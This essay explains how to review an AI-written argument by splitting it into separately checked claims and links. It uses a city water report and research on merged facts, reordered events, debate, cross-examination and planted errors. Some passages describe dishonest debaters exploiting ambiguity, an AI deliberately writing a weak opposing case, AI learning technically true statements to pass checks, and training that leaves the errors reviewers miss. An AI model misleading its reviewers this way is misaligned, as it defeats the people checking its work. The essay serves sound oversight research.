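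If one reviewer checks each claim, and each reviewer independently has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound claim, each version passes all six claim checks 74% of the time (0.95⁶). If a majority of three reviewers decides each claim, each version passes 96% of the time. More careful claim checks therefore raise the faulty argument's chance of passing as much as the sound one's.

Only the link check can distinguish the sound version of the argument from the faulty one. Suppose a single reviewer does this check, and wrongly rejects 5% of sound inferences and accepts 30% of bad ones. If panels of three review the claims, the sound version passes the whole review 91% of the time and the faulty version passes 29% of the time. A coordinator with a few extra reviewers should probably add them to the link check.

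### True facts about different people

Researchers first measured one of these errors in biographies. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) collected 500 names, each shared by an average of 4.6 people on Wikipedia. They gave language models five Wikipedia passages for each name and asked for a biography. Llama-13b-chat wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The swimmer Dick Hanley was born in 1936, and the Dick Hanley who died in 1970 was known for American football, but a reader would picture one person who died young.

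A scoring method called FActScore gives this biography 100%. It splits a text into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each, and reports the share that a source such as Wikipedia supports. Chiang and Lee's repair, D-FActScore, first groups the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then checks each group against a single person's page. Human annotators applied both methods to 100 biographies from each of three models:

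| Model | Facts supported when checked separately | Facts supported when checked by person |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |

Llama scored higher than Tulu when facts were checked separately, but lower when they were grouped. Llama was good at copying sentences from its sources, so its facts scored well individually, but it was worse at keeping facts about different people separate. An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the three models the same way but found smaller drops in score, such as from 95.3% to 86.4% for Llama.

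These models are long out of date, and nobody seems to have published results for current models on the same names. A coordinator can still use the repair. If every packet states that "Dick Hanley" means the swimmer born in 1936, the reviewer checking the death date can see that the date belongs to someone else.

Chiang and Lee acknowledge that grouping by person doesn't help with false relations between facts. They give the example of a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the second doesn't explain the first.

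### True events in a false order

Words like "because" are easy to lose when someone splits a sentence. An example in *CREDENCE* divides "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline" into a statement about the crash and another about the website. Reviewers could approve both even if the website had gone offline an hour before the crash.

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) tested this weakness with a set of texts called MontageLie. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, the couple break up, and she later goes out with John. The misleading version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

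The researchers started with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini broke each summary into events. A program then shuffled the events, and the model rewrote them one at a time, presenting each as happening after the last. They made four misleading versions of each summary this way. In the easiest to detect, 80% to 90% of pairs of events were in the wrong order, and in the hardest only 5% to 15% were. Annotators who examined 200 versions found that nearly all kept the events intact but changed the meaning.

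Checkers received the original book text or transcript and rated how well each summary matched it. The score is the chance that a checker rates a random truthful summary above a random misleading one, so guessing gives 50. These results all come from GPT-4o-mini:

| What the model checked | Easiest versions | Hardest versions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each fact separately (FActScore) | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
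| The whole summary | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| Facts and their order (DoveScore) | 69.1 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

Checking facts separately was no better than guessing. Reading the whole summary raised the score by about 14 points, but the model still rated the misleading text higher in more than a third of cases. No other model did better on average with the whole text; the best, Qwen3-32B, scored 63.5, and the smallest were close to chance. Three methods that checked whole sentences instead of atomic facts scored between 51.6 and 56.6.

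DoveScore is the repair that Zheng and colleagues propose. It separates events from descriptions, which don't depend on time, and checks each statement against the source. It then compares the order of the true events in the source with their order in the summary:

score = a × E × O + (1 − a) × D

Here, a is the share of statements that describe events, E is the share of events that are true, and D is the share of descriptions that are true. O is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order.

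Suppose a summary contains eight events and two descriptions, all true. Eight events form 28 pairs. If 24 pairs are in the wrong order, O is 0.14 and the score is 0.31, far below the 1.0 that a truthful summary should get. If only two pairs are wrong, the score is 0.94. A truthful summary would also get 0.94 if the model misordered two pairs while sorting its events. This may be why DoveScore does so poorly on the hardest versions.

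DoveScore beat FActScore by 14.8 points and the best sentence-based method by 8.6, but it beat a plain reading of the whole summary by only one point. It also checks just one relation. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) likewise criticizes such methods in general for adding one feature to what is still a list of separate facts. *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) describes a different approach, in which a system uses a model to determine whether one event caused, enabled, prevented or was intended to bring about another, then compares the answers for the claim and the evidence.

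A coordinator can use the same idea without special software. If an argument depends on the new treatment having stopped the complaints, "The complaints stopped after the treatment changed" should be a separate premise, with dates as evidence, so that a claim reviewer can reject it.

GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and no results from newer models on MontageLie appear to be public. Arranged facts can still mislead more recent models, as Hu and colleagues showed with true posts that suggested false rumours. *VisualMontage* (2026) extends that work to sequences of authentic images and proposes measuring how often a model's verdict changes when the same material appears in a different order. Verdicts may also vary when the order stays the same, so the measure needs repeated runs in a fixed order as a baseline. A coordinator could test an AI link reviewer this way by shuffling the premises, since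 their order shouldn't affect whether the conclusion follows.

### True observations and a false relation

In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on scientific claims. They suspected that models often check only the most prominent part of a claim and accept the rest. Ordinary tests can't reveal this, because the error in their false claims is usually a wrong number or name in the most prominent part.

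The researchers therefore built false claims whose prominent parts were true. They began with a true claim and its source (a clinical trial report, a scientific table or a chart). They used both to derive five observations that a reader could take directly from the source, three statements relating the observations, and three broader conclusions. They then changed one of these statements or conclusions, for example by extending a finding to a wider group, and rewrote the claim to match, leaving all five observations true. After people removed ambiguous cases, about 200 false claims remained for each type of source.

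In an invented example, lead levels fell in the north of a city after it replaced the pipes, but fell in the south before it did. Someone who claims that the new pipes reduced lead in both districts is right that lead fell in both, but wrong about the cause in the south.

This table shows how often three of the eight main models rejected ordinary false claims, followed by how often they rejected false claims of the new kind:

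| Model | Clinical trials | Scientific tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.1% → 88.7% | 93.0% → 91.0% | 92.5% → 87.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6% → 86.2% | 92.5% → 89.5% | 94.8% → 83.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.6% → 73.9% | 89.0% → 74.0% | 87.3% → 60.6% |

All eight models did worse on the new claims for every type of source, but the differences between models partly reflect how strict they were. On charts, Gemini accepted 75.6% of true claims, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.4 and 52.6% for Claude. On clinical trials, the published rates imply that Gemini and Claude were about equally good at telling the new claims from true ones (d′ of about 1.7 and 1.8), and that GPT-5.4 was somewhat better (about 2.1). All three had a higher d′ with ordinary false claims (2.2 for Gemini, 2.1 for Claude and 2.4 for GPT-5.4), so the new claims were harder to recognise and didn't just make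 the models more lenient.

Every model in this test was given the complete claim and all the evidence, so the results are about reviewing whole arguments. They show that a reader can have all the material and still combine it incorrectly.

When Liu and colleagues then listed the five observations for the models, accuracy stayed level on clinical trials, rose slightly on tables and fell on charts. Adding the statements that related the observations raised accuracy on all three. Adding the broader conclusions brought accuracy close to its maximum on trials and tables, but by then the models had been given the right conclusion and only had to compare it with the claim.

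A link packet that lists true premises side by side may therefore not be enough. The reviewer also needs someone to state how the premises relate, or a question that makes the reviewer work it out. The AI that wrote the argument is a poor choice for stating the relations, because a wrong relation is the error the reviewer is looking for.

When the researchers told Gemini to list the parts of each claim and accept it only if the evidence supported every part, it rejected more of the new false claims but also more true ones. It still did worse on the new claims than it had on ordinary false claims. Training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on examples of these errors also made it reject more claims of every kind but didn't improve its reasoning. Larger Qwen3 models did improve, but the 32-billion-parameter version still rejected only 73.4% of the new false claims about clinical trials, compared with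 93.6% of ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues don't propose a fix that worked, and results for later models on their claims don't seem to be available.

### How much link checks find

*Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) has the closest comparison of claim checks and link checks. It examines 2,598 answers that three open models gave to questions requiring several facts. One question was which film had the director who was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. Qwen3-8B correctly found that Norman Jewison, who directed *Moonstruck*, was born in 1926 and that Nicole Holofcener, who directed *Please Give*, was born in 1960. It also correctly concluded that Jewison was born first, but then answered *Please Give*.

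Human annotators found 2,059 answers in which the evidence or earlier steps supported every step. In 145 of these, or 7.0%, the reasoning still failed to establish the answer or addressed the wrong question. Nobody planted these errors, so the rate gives some idea of how often small models make them.

Chu and colleagues then tested automatic checkers, each set to wrongly flag at most 5% of the good answers. Three programs that compared an answer's statements with the evidence, much as claim checks do, caught at most 11.0% of the 145. A judge that saw only the reasoning and the final answer, as in a link check, caught 42.8%. This is good evidence that a link check finds faults that claim checks miss, though the judge still missed more than half. The judge caught 56.5% of the cases where the reasoning established the right answer but the model gave a different one, as with the two films.

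The link judge was weakest when the reasoning addressed the wrong question, catching only 13.7% of those cases. Another judge, which compared the reasoning with the original question, caught 66.7%. A coordinator has to make the same comparison. If the city asked whether to change its treatment method and the report proves only that the new method is safe, every claim and link can pass its check even though the report doesn't answer the city's question.

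Chu and colleagues also propose a repair in training, which is to show a model pairs of examples in which a change to the evidence, question or reasoning should change what follows from it. After this training, an average of 6.2% of answers across three models and three sets of questions had sound steps but insufficient reasoning, the lowest rate of any training method they tried. Although the training helps an AI write better arguments, a city still has to check them.

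### Premises that clash only together

No two of the three spending plans in the first table contradict each other. The city could buy the pumps and repair the reservoir, or do either one within the limit, but it could not do both within the limit. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that any method that only compares claims in pairs can miss conflicts like this.

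A conflict can also involve more statements. Suppose ten valves are arranged in a ring, each open or closed, and there is one statement for each pair of neighbors, either that their positions are the same or that they are different. If an odd number of the statements are "different", they can't all be true, because going once around the ring would bring you back to the first valve in the opposite position. Yet any nine of the ten are compatible, so giving five statements to one reviewer and five to another wouldn't reveal the conflict.

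QXR, the repair proposed by He and colleagues, has a language model judge whether the claims in a group are compatible. If they aren't, the system tests each half of the group. When the claims within each half are compatible, the conflict must involve claims from both halves, so the system keeps one half fixed while it narrows down the other. Once it finds a small conflicting group, it removes as few claims as it can to end the conflict, then checks again.

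On groups of about 28 claims with planted contradictions, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 57.4% of the claims it should have kept when asked directly for the largest compatible set, and 96.8% with QXR. QXR also raised the share of kept claims that belonged in the set from 65.4% to 98.5%. But on a second collection of claims, Opus did slightly better without QXR. On passages retrieved for search questions, QXR led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to keep more good claims but also more bad ones.

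The largest gain came from planted contradictions that were each between two claims, so it doesn't show that QXR can find conflicts among three or more. QXR also can't identify which conflicting claim is false. For the spending plans, it would delete one of the three, but a coordinator should ask the author which one to give up.

### True but misleading statements

Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue that even a perfect logical check lets misleading statements through. If someone writes that John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her, most readers will assume that the fight came first and helped cause the decision. In formal logic, "and" implies neither, so the statement passes the check even if John had already made up his mind.

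Their other examples start from the single fact that tariffs for France will go up by 10%. Each of these statements follows from it logically:

- Tariffs will go up for France or for some other European countries. Readers infer that other countries may be affected.
- If interest rates don't fall, tariffs for France will go up. Readers infer that a fall in interest rates would prevent this.
- It is possible that tariffs for France will go up. Readers infer that they may not.

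The last example is the most relevant to an AI's report. An author that knows the water will fall below the standard in January can truthfully write that it may do so.

Chan and colleagues propose a repair called claim expansion. A language model lists what readers are likely to infer from a statement, and a logical checker tests each inference. The statement's score is the share of inferences that pass. For "The city's water averages 20 °C", one likely inference is that the water stays close to 20 °C, which the monthly readings would refute. They haven't tested the method. The score could also hide a serious error, since a statement with nine harmless inferences that pass and one that fails scores 0.9, even if the conclusion depends entirely on the one that fails.

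They consider the objection that a checker could add a second test alongside the logical one. They reply that rejecting everything that fails either test would also reject inferences people reasonably accept, while rejecting only what fails both would still let the misleading statements through. Another objection is that liars prefer plain assertions to clever wording. They reply that an AI could learn to produce technically true statements if those get past the checks. That is a prediction, but Hu and colleagues' system, which deceives using only true posts, makes it plausible. They also doubt that showing users the logical steps would help, because many people won't read them or won't notice what a statement merely suggests.

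Separate review offers some protection against a misleading premise, because a link reviewer who takes "Nobody fell ill during the trial" literally can point out that perhaps nobody drank the water. But separate review doesn't protect against a misleading root claim, since the city can misunderstand the result even if every check is correct.

Omitted facts are harder to deal with because the reviewer has nothing to examine. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) sorts omissions in news stories into eight types, including missing comparisons, missing consequences and risks that the story plays down. A reviewer can use such a list to think of questions, such as whether the method has failed anywhere, but still has to find the answers. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) describes a test that pairs short news previews with their full articles, so the researchers could look up what each preview left out.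 A city with only the AI's report has no full article, so somebody has to search for the missing facts elsewhere.

### From short texts to long arguments

MontageLie's results apply best to arguments about what caused an event, such as an inquiry into a contaminated reservoir. Readers normally infer the order of events in a story from the order of its sentences. In most other arguments, the premises could appear in any order and still support the same conclusion. The water report's six premises contain no sequence of events, so checking their order would not expose the January fault.

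The scientific claims are closer to the water report, because their faults often lie in a condition or a comparison. But researchers planted those faults, and an actual report may contain more or fewer. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (2026), which describes a competition in checking claims against scientific papers, notes that most of the mismatches are fairly easy for people to spot and that nobody knows how common they are in real papers. It adds that checking a claim about a cited work often means reading the whole work, far more than a model has to do in these tests.

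Both kinds of review probably work less well on longer texts. A model that read MontageLie's summaries whole did poorly even though they averaged only 259 words. In a long report, facts that conflict may be many pages apart. With separate review, they may also be in different branches of the tree, where no link reviewer sees both. Branches may also share a source. One might cite a survey of water samples and another a health study based on the same samples. If the conclusion rests on the two branches agreeing, the coordinator has counted one set of samples twice. With 20 pieces of evidence, there are 190 pairs that might share a source.

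We also learn little from these tests about how well human reviewers find such errors. People checked facts in the biography study, but their verdicts were the standard for judging the automatic version. The other tests measured only how well models and other programs did. MontageLie's annotators could tell that a shuffled summary differed in meaning from the true one, but they had the true one to compare it with. A chief engineer who gets only the shuffled account would have to notice the problem without seeing the true one.

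## Checking how the steps fit together and measuring what gets through

A person has to see both of two conflicting facts to notice the conflict, so checking how the steps fit together requires showing someone more of the argument. The coordinator can still limit how much each person doing these checks sees and withhold the report's prose from most of them.

### Link reviewers

The water report's link packet asks only whether the conclusion follows from the premises. A fuller packet would ask three questions:

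1. Can all the premises be true at the same time?
2. If they are all true, does the conclusion follow? If not, describe a case in which they are true and it is false.
3. Does the conclusion answer the question that the city asked?

Asking the first question would reveal spending plans that exceed the budget only when added together, and asking the second would reveal the January fault. Asking the third would reveal that a report proves the new method is safe when the city wanted to know whether to switch to it.

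Barnes and Christiano added a similar question to their debates, because a dishonest debater could make only correct claims and still create a misleading impression. In each round, the debaters could then also argue about which answer the claims supported. According to *Writeup*, an earlier account of the same project by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, the dishonest debater in such arguments often broke the problem down in the wrong way, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer within that breakdown.

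A link reviewer who sees only the author's breakdown may not think of a different one. One remedy is to show the reviewer the conclusion first and ask what would have to be true for it to hold. If the conclusion is that treated water will be safe every day of the year, the reviewer may well write "The method has to work in winter" and then, on seeing the premises, find that none of them covers this.

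The link reviewer has to see the conclusion. The coordinator could disguise the subject by replacing its terms with letters, as in "Method M removes 99.9% of G at 20 °C" and "W averages 20 °C over the year". The reviewer could still see that an average can hide variation, but would no longer know that W is river water, which gets cold in winter. Disguise probably works better for arguments that depend only on logic than for arguments about the world.

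Link checks miss many faulty arguments, so the coordinator also needs other checks. In Chu and colleagues' tests, an AI judge that saw only the reasoning and the final answer caught 42.8% of the cases in which each step was sound but the whole argument was not.

### One table of definitions

A term can change meaning between packets without any reviewer noticing. To prevent this, the coordinator can keep a single table of definitions and copy the relevant rows, word for word, into every packet that uses a term. The repair that ties each fact in a biography to one named person works in the same way. The water report's table might contain these rows:

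| Term | Definition in every packet |
|---|---|
| The city's water | The water entering the treatment plant |
| Listed germs | The germs named in the laboratory's trial plan |
| Average temperature | The mean of the twelve monthly figures |
| Safe to drink | Not expected to make anyone ill, including infants |

The table reveals little about the argument if each packet contains only the rows it needs. But a badly chosen definition can make a premise true without any evidence for it. If "safe to drink" meant "meets the standard", premise A, that water meeting the standard is safe to drink, would be true by definition, and nobody would check whether the standard protects infants. The table also wouldn't expose the January fault by itself, because that fault lies in how two statements use the same temperature, not in an unclear word.

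Someone who hasn't read the report should write the definitions. Barnes and Christiano's experiments included a similar role, the question-definer, whom debaters could ask what the wording of a physics problem meant. The question-definer knew about as much physics as the judges and could read other problems from the same set, but saw neither the debate nor the answer. A city could give the job to somebody who has read the standard and the laboratory's trial plan. However, Barnes and Christiano used the role only to settle what the original problem meant, and needed another method for terms the debaters introduced.

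### Comparing steps in pairs

A pair reviewer receives two statements and lists the conditions under which each holds. Given statements 1 and 4, they would write "water at 20 °C" for one and "an average of 20 °C over a year" for the other. They can notice the difference without seeing the conclusion.

An argument with n steps has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of steps, so the six premises of the water report make 15 pairs. In a longer argument, the coordinator can save work by comparing only steps that share a term, a unit, a place or a source.

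Many differences are harmless. If pair reviewers wrongly flag 5% of harmless pairs, they will flag at least one of 15 such pairs 54% of the time. A flag therefore shouldn't count as a rejection, but the coordinator can turn it into an extra question for the link reviewer: "Premise 1 concerns water at 20 °C and premise 4 concerns a yearly average. Does this difference affect the conclusion?" A link reviewer who had overlooked the difference would probably consider it when asked.

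Checking steps in pairs can't reveal every conflict, because the three spending plans conflict only when all three are considered together. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* makes a similar point about scientific evidence, where uncertainties can be linked across a group of papers even when no two of the papers are linked.

### Asking the author what a term meant

Barnes and colleagues found that breaking off a small piece of an argument tends to make it ambiguous, and that a dishonest debater can exploit this. The debater makes two claims:

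1. X is true.
2. If X is true, then Y is true.

X has two possible meanings. Under the first, X is true but doesn't support Y, and under the second, X would support Y but is false. When an opponent disputes that X is true, the debater adopts the first meaning, and when the opponent disputes that X supports Y, the debater switches to the second. In the water report, X could be "The city's water is at 20 °C", meaning either on average or every day.

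One physics problem in these debates concerned an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but not enough to make the tub overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would make the tub overflow, but the displacement doesn't increase. The honest debater struggled to explain the switch between the two meanings in the short space allowed.

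The remedy was cross-examination. The organisers keep a copy of each debater as it was when it made a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument has since come under attack. If its answers give the statement a consistent meaning, the opponent attacks whichever claim is false under that meaning. If they are inconsistent, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction.

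For example, a dishonest debater claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). Part of its argument is that two primes lie "between 5 and 10". Under cross-examination, it says that this range excludes 5, which leaves only 7, so the claim is false. If it had included 5, the claim would have been true, but the ranges would have overlapped and the opponent could have challenged the way they add up.

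Because nobody can save a copy of a person, Barnes and colleagues suggested that human debaters work in teams of two. One partner leaves the room, later reads the debate only up to the disputed statement, and answers the question. This gives debaters a reason to start by writing down clearly what they mean.

A coordinator can do this with an AI author by reopening its session from just after it finished the report. The coordinator might ask, "When you compared the city's water with the trials, did you mean the water's temperature on each day or its average over the year?" If the author meant each day, the thermometer readings refute the claim, and if it meant the average, the link reviewer can reject the inference. The coordinator should offer fixed answers, because a free reply would give the author another chance to persuade. Asking several copies of the author also makes sense, since a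 model's answers can vary by chance.

Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination was promising in practice debates, but they did not publish success rates and suspected that a sufficiently evasive debater might defeat it. Cross-examination also can't solve the obfuscated arguments problem, where every term may be clear and even the argument's author may be unable to identify the false step.

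### A last reader who can only reject

Neutral packets can't show what a report leaves out or what its conclusion suggests to an ordinary reader, so somebody has to read the report itself. The coordinator can let one person do this, but that person may only reject the argument, not approve it. They start after everyone else has recorded a verdict, aren't told those verdicts, and either name a specific fault or raise no objection.

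Persuasive prose might stop this reader from objecting, but the argument still fails if other reviewers have rejected it. Adding the reader therefore can't make a faulty argument more likely to pass, unless the other reviewers become careless because they expect somebody to catch their mistakes. In the water case, the chief engineer could take this role. She might think of January, remember a city where the method failed, or notice that the coordinator left out a premise when splitting the report.

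The last reader may also reject sound arguments. In Park and colleagues' study, people who read complete explanations noticed 39.4% of skipped steps but also reported errors in 15.5% of sound explanations. Under the earlier assumptions about link and claim checks, 91% of sound water reports and 29% of faulty ones passed. If she performed like Park's participants and her judgments were independent of the other reviewers', those figures would fall to about 77% and 18%.

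To limit the damage, a fresh reviewer can check each objection, seeing only the objection and the steps it concerns. This would save some sound arguments, but the reviewer may dismiss a correct objection. A last reader also doesn't protect against an author who wants a rejection. If the city's present treatment is dangerous, a report that provokes the engineer into rejecting a good alternative does harm too. Nobody seems to have tested such a reader in an experiment.

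### Would the same reviewers approve the opposite?

Tor Økland Barstad's proposal for argument networks turns several of these checks into rules that a program can apply. An AI writes its argument as a network of nodes. Each node contains either an assumption or one inference from listed assumptions to a conclusion, and other nodes can use that conclusion as an assumption. Every link is marked, and every unclear term is defined. Reviewers judge each node on its own, preferably without knowing what the whole argument is about.

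Barstad would have software predict human reviewers' answers about the nodes, and people would test only a small share of the predictions. A scoring rule then combines the predicted answers into a score for the network. The rule might give more weight to reviewers who are hard to fool, lower the score for long chains of reasoning, or allow only a few fixed forms of inference. It can also use standard questions about how the pieces join, such as whether a node lists every assumption it relies on.

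The most useful part for a coordinator is a test for what Barstad calls wiggle room. The AI has to write the best argument it can for a claim and, separately, the best argument for the opposite claim. If both score high, the rules have allowed the reviewers to approve at least one false conclusion.

For the water report, the opposite claim is that the treated water will be unsafe to drink on at least one day of the year. The AI might argue that the laboratory showed the method works at 20 °C, that the city's water is colder than 20 °C in January, and that the method will therefore fail in January. That argument is also faulty, because trials at 20 °C don't show that the method fails at 12 °C. If the same link reviewers approve both arguments, they are accepting conclusions about cold water from evidence that doesn't cover it.

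This test doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. Suppose a coordinator tries it on ten questions, and for each one the AI writes a sound argument for the true side and a faulty one, with a combination error, for the false side. If sound arguments pass 91% of the time and faulty ones 29%, independently, both pass on about 26% of questions, and each such case is a contradiction. The coordinator then has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one contradiction in ten questions.

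Barstad accepts that low wiggle room is necessary but not sufficient for a good procedure. A procedure that rejects every argument never contradicts itself, and neither does one that approves only the conclusions its designer likes. He would therefore also measure how many questions a scoring rule can settle, and would let it use only questions from a fixed list so that nobody could build a preferred conclusion into it.

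The test also depends on the AI trying equally hard on both sides, and Barstad leaves open how to ensure this. An AI that wants the city to adopt the new method could deliberately write a weak case against it. Asking a different model for the opposing case would help. Barstad's full scheme is meant for future superhuman systems and relies on accurate predictions of human judgment. But a city could run the wiggle-room test today with ordinary reviewers.

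### When a computer checks every step

A formal proof is the strictest form of the link check. The author writes each statement in an exact language, and a program checks that every inference follows from earlier results exactly as written, so no condition can disappear between steps.

The water argument shows how this works. Let T(d) be the water's temperature on day d, in °C, and R(d) the share of listed germs that the method removes that day. Statements 1 and 4 become:

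- If T(d) = 20, then R(d) ≥ 99.9%.
- The mean of T(d) over the year is 20.

The author needs to prove that R(d) ≥ 99.9% for every d. The program lets the author use the first statement only if T(d) = 20 for each day, and the second statement doesn't establish that. The proof therefore fails at this step, where a tired link reviewer might miss the gap.

In November 2026 this kind of checking settled the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a printed version would be far too long for any human to check. Alpöge instead published about 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A small program called the kernel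 checks the logic, and kernels exist in several programming languages because different versions are unlikely to share a bug.

The communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran the checkers on an inert export of the proof to avoid any malicious code in the original files. The export worked much like a packet because the checkers received the argument without anything else the author might have included. Certification didn't require anyone to find the proof convincing, and Alpöge himself said he had released it before mastering the mathematics around it.

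People still have to check whether the formal statement matches what they meant. *Claude face à Riemann*, from menow.fr, points out that a program can run without errors and still not solve the announced problem if someone has weakened or changed the statement. The checkers therefore confirmed the wording of the problem separately from the proof.

They had a good starting point, because Alpöge had not written the statement for the occasion. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib. If a trusted file contains such a statement, Lean's Comparator tool can guarantee that a submitted proof establishes the same statement, assuming among other things that the kernel is correct. If a second kernel is switched on, the guarantee requires only one of the two to be correct.

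A comparison can't show that the trusted file is right. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) describes further checks by the mathematician Andrew Sutherland. He confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms and did not assume the hypothesis. He also checked whether the proof could be used to prove a statement known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This second check might well reveal a mistake in the formal definition, because the equivalent statement might no longer follow.

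A coordinator can use both ideas without special software. Someone other than the author should write the root claim, ideally before seeing the argument, and then test its meaning by asking what follows from it. If the root claim is that the water will be safe on every day of the year, it follows that the water will be safe on 15 January. If the claim is instead that the average germ count over the year will meet the standard, that conclusion doesn't follow, and even a flawless proof of the claim wouldn't show that the city's water will be safe that day.

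Formal proof can't replace claim checks on arguments about the world. A program can confirm that a conclusion follows from the laboratory's results, but not that the laboratory measured correctly. Someone also has to translate the argument into formal notation, and if they use the same symbol, T, for both the yearly average and the daily temperature, the program will accept the January fault.

### Planting errors

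Outside formal proof, the coordinator can't know how many faults get past the reviewers without testing them on faults that somebody has planted. A good test could go as follows:

1. Collect reports whose arguments experts have already checked and found sound.
2. Make one copy of each with a false step, one with a combination error and only true steps, and one with a harmless change in wording.
3. Send the copies, at random, to whole-argument review, to claim checks alone, or to claim checks with link checks.
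4. Give each procedure the same total reviewing time.
5. Record how many faults of each type it misses and how many sound versions it rejects.

The errors should go into the reports before anyone splits them, because splitting may hide or correct an error. The people who split and review the reports shouldn't know which ones contain errors, and they should resemble the people who will do the real work. Barnes and Christiano found that paid online workers judged poorly, partly because they weren't paying attention, and began screening workers with a short test of critical reasoning.

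Misses have to be reported by type. The next table applies the earlier error rates (5% of sound steps wrongly rejected, 30% of bad ones missed) to an argument with six premises, where a panel of three reviews each claim and one person reviews the link.

| Procedure | False steps missed | Combination errors missed | Sound arguments rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim checks alone | 21% | 96% | 4% |
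| Claim checks and a link check | 20% | 29% | 9% |

If a test included only false steps, the link check would appear to add almost nothing. If the results for false steps and combination errors were averaged together, readers wouldn't see that claim checks alone miss nearly every combination error. The figures for whole-argument review would have to come from the experiment itself. Giving half the whole-argument reviewers the author's original prose and the other half a plain version would also show how much the prose misleads them. Researchers could then measure, on the same arguments, what is gained and lost by giving reviewers separate steps.

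Small tests can be falsely reassuring. Suppose reviewers catch all 30 planted errors. If their true miss rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

Catching all 30 planted errors is still compatible with a miss rate of about 10%. If only 15 of the 30 were combination errors, the upper limit on the miss rate for that type is about 18%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 planted errors without a miss. The formula is for independent trials, so 30 errors in one report, or 30 verdicts from copies of one AI model, provide less evidence than 30 independent trials would.

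### Planted faults in research papers

AI reviewers did poorly in a large test of this kind. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, started with 133 papers from leading AI conferences. They had a language model map how each paper's results supported its conclusions and main findings, then break one of those connections. Sometimes the model presented a correlation as a cause. In one paper it added a claim of a 7% improvement that no experiment supported, and in another it lowered a score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807 so the results no longer matched the conclusion.

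This produced 391 faulty versions. Dycke and Gurevych also made 540 versions with harmless changes, such as British instead of American spelling, passive instead of active sentences, or a different layout. Twelve automatic reviewers then reviewed the papers. For each one, the researchers compared the number of remarks about soundness, the share of positive remarks and the overall score.

The faults did not have a significantly larger effect than the harmless changes on any reviewer, by any measure. To check that their method could detect a difference, the researchers built an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the fault and lowered the score. This reviewer showed a clear effect on all three measures. On average, its response to faults differed from its response to harmless changes by 1.70 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for the best real reviewer.

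Every reviewer in this test received a whole paper, or as much of one as it could take in, so the result is about AI reviewers who see the whole argument, not reviewers who each see a separate step. The models included GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, which are now old, and current models may do much better. The comparison measures average effects, so some individual reviews may have caught a fault. People who checked a sample of the edits judged that about 90% of them damaged the paper's soundness.

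The harmless versions were essential because even trivial edits changed the reviews a great deal. Each system reviewed both an original paper and a harmlessly edited copy. Of all the distinct points in the two reviews, an average of only 27% appeared in both for the least stable system, and 57% for the most stable. Without the harmless versions, a coordinator might credit a reviewer with noticing a planted fault when any small edit would have changed the verdict.

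### Errors that training selects for

Planted errors may also be easier to catch than an AI's own. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues this about AI systems that do safety research. Developers train these systems partly on human approval, which removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. The remaining errors therefore tend to be the kinds that reviewers are worst at catching, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive them.

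This can distort a test. As a simplified example, suppose reviewers miss 10% of arithmetic mistakes and 60% of missing conditions, so a test with equal numbers of each finds a miss rate of 35%. Suppose also that an AI starts out making both mistakes equally often, and training then removes every mistake that reviewers catch. Six missing conditions now remain for each arithmetic mistake, and reviewers miss 53% of this new mixture. The AI makes fewer mistakes than before, but the original test understates the share that reviewers miss.

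People who plant errors may also overlook the kinds an AI makes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of an AI doing research that writes a test for scheming (pursuing hidden goals) and names the file "scheming_test.py". The name could reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not look for it.

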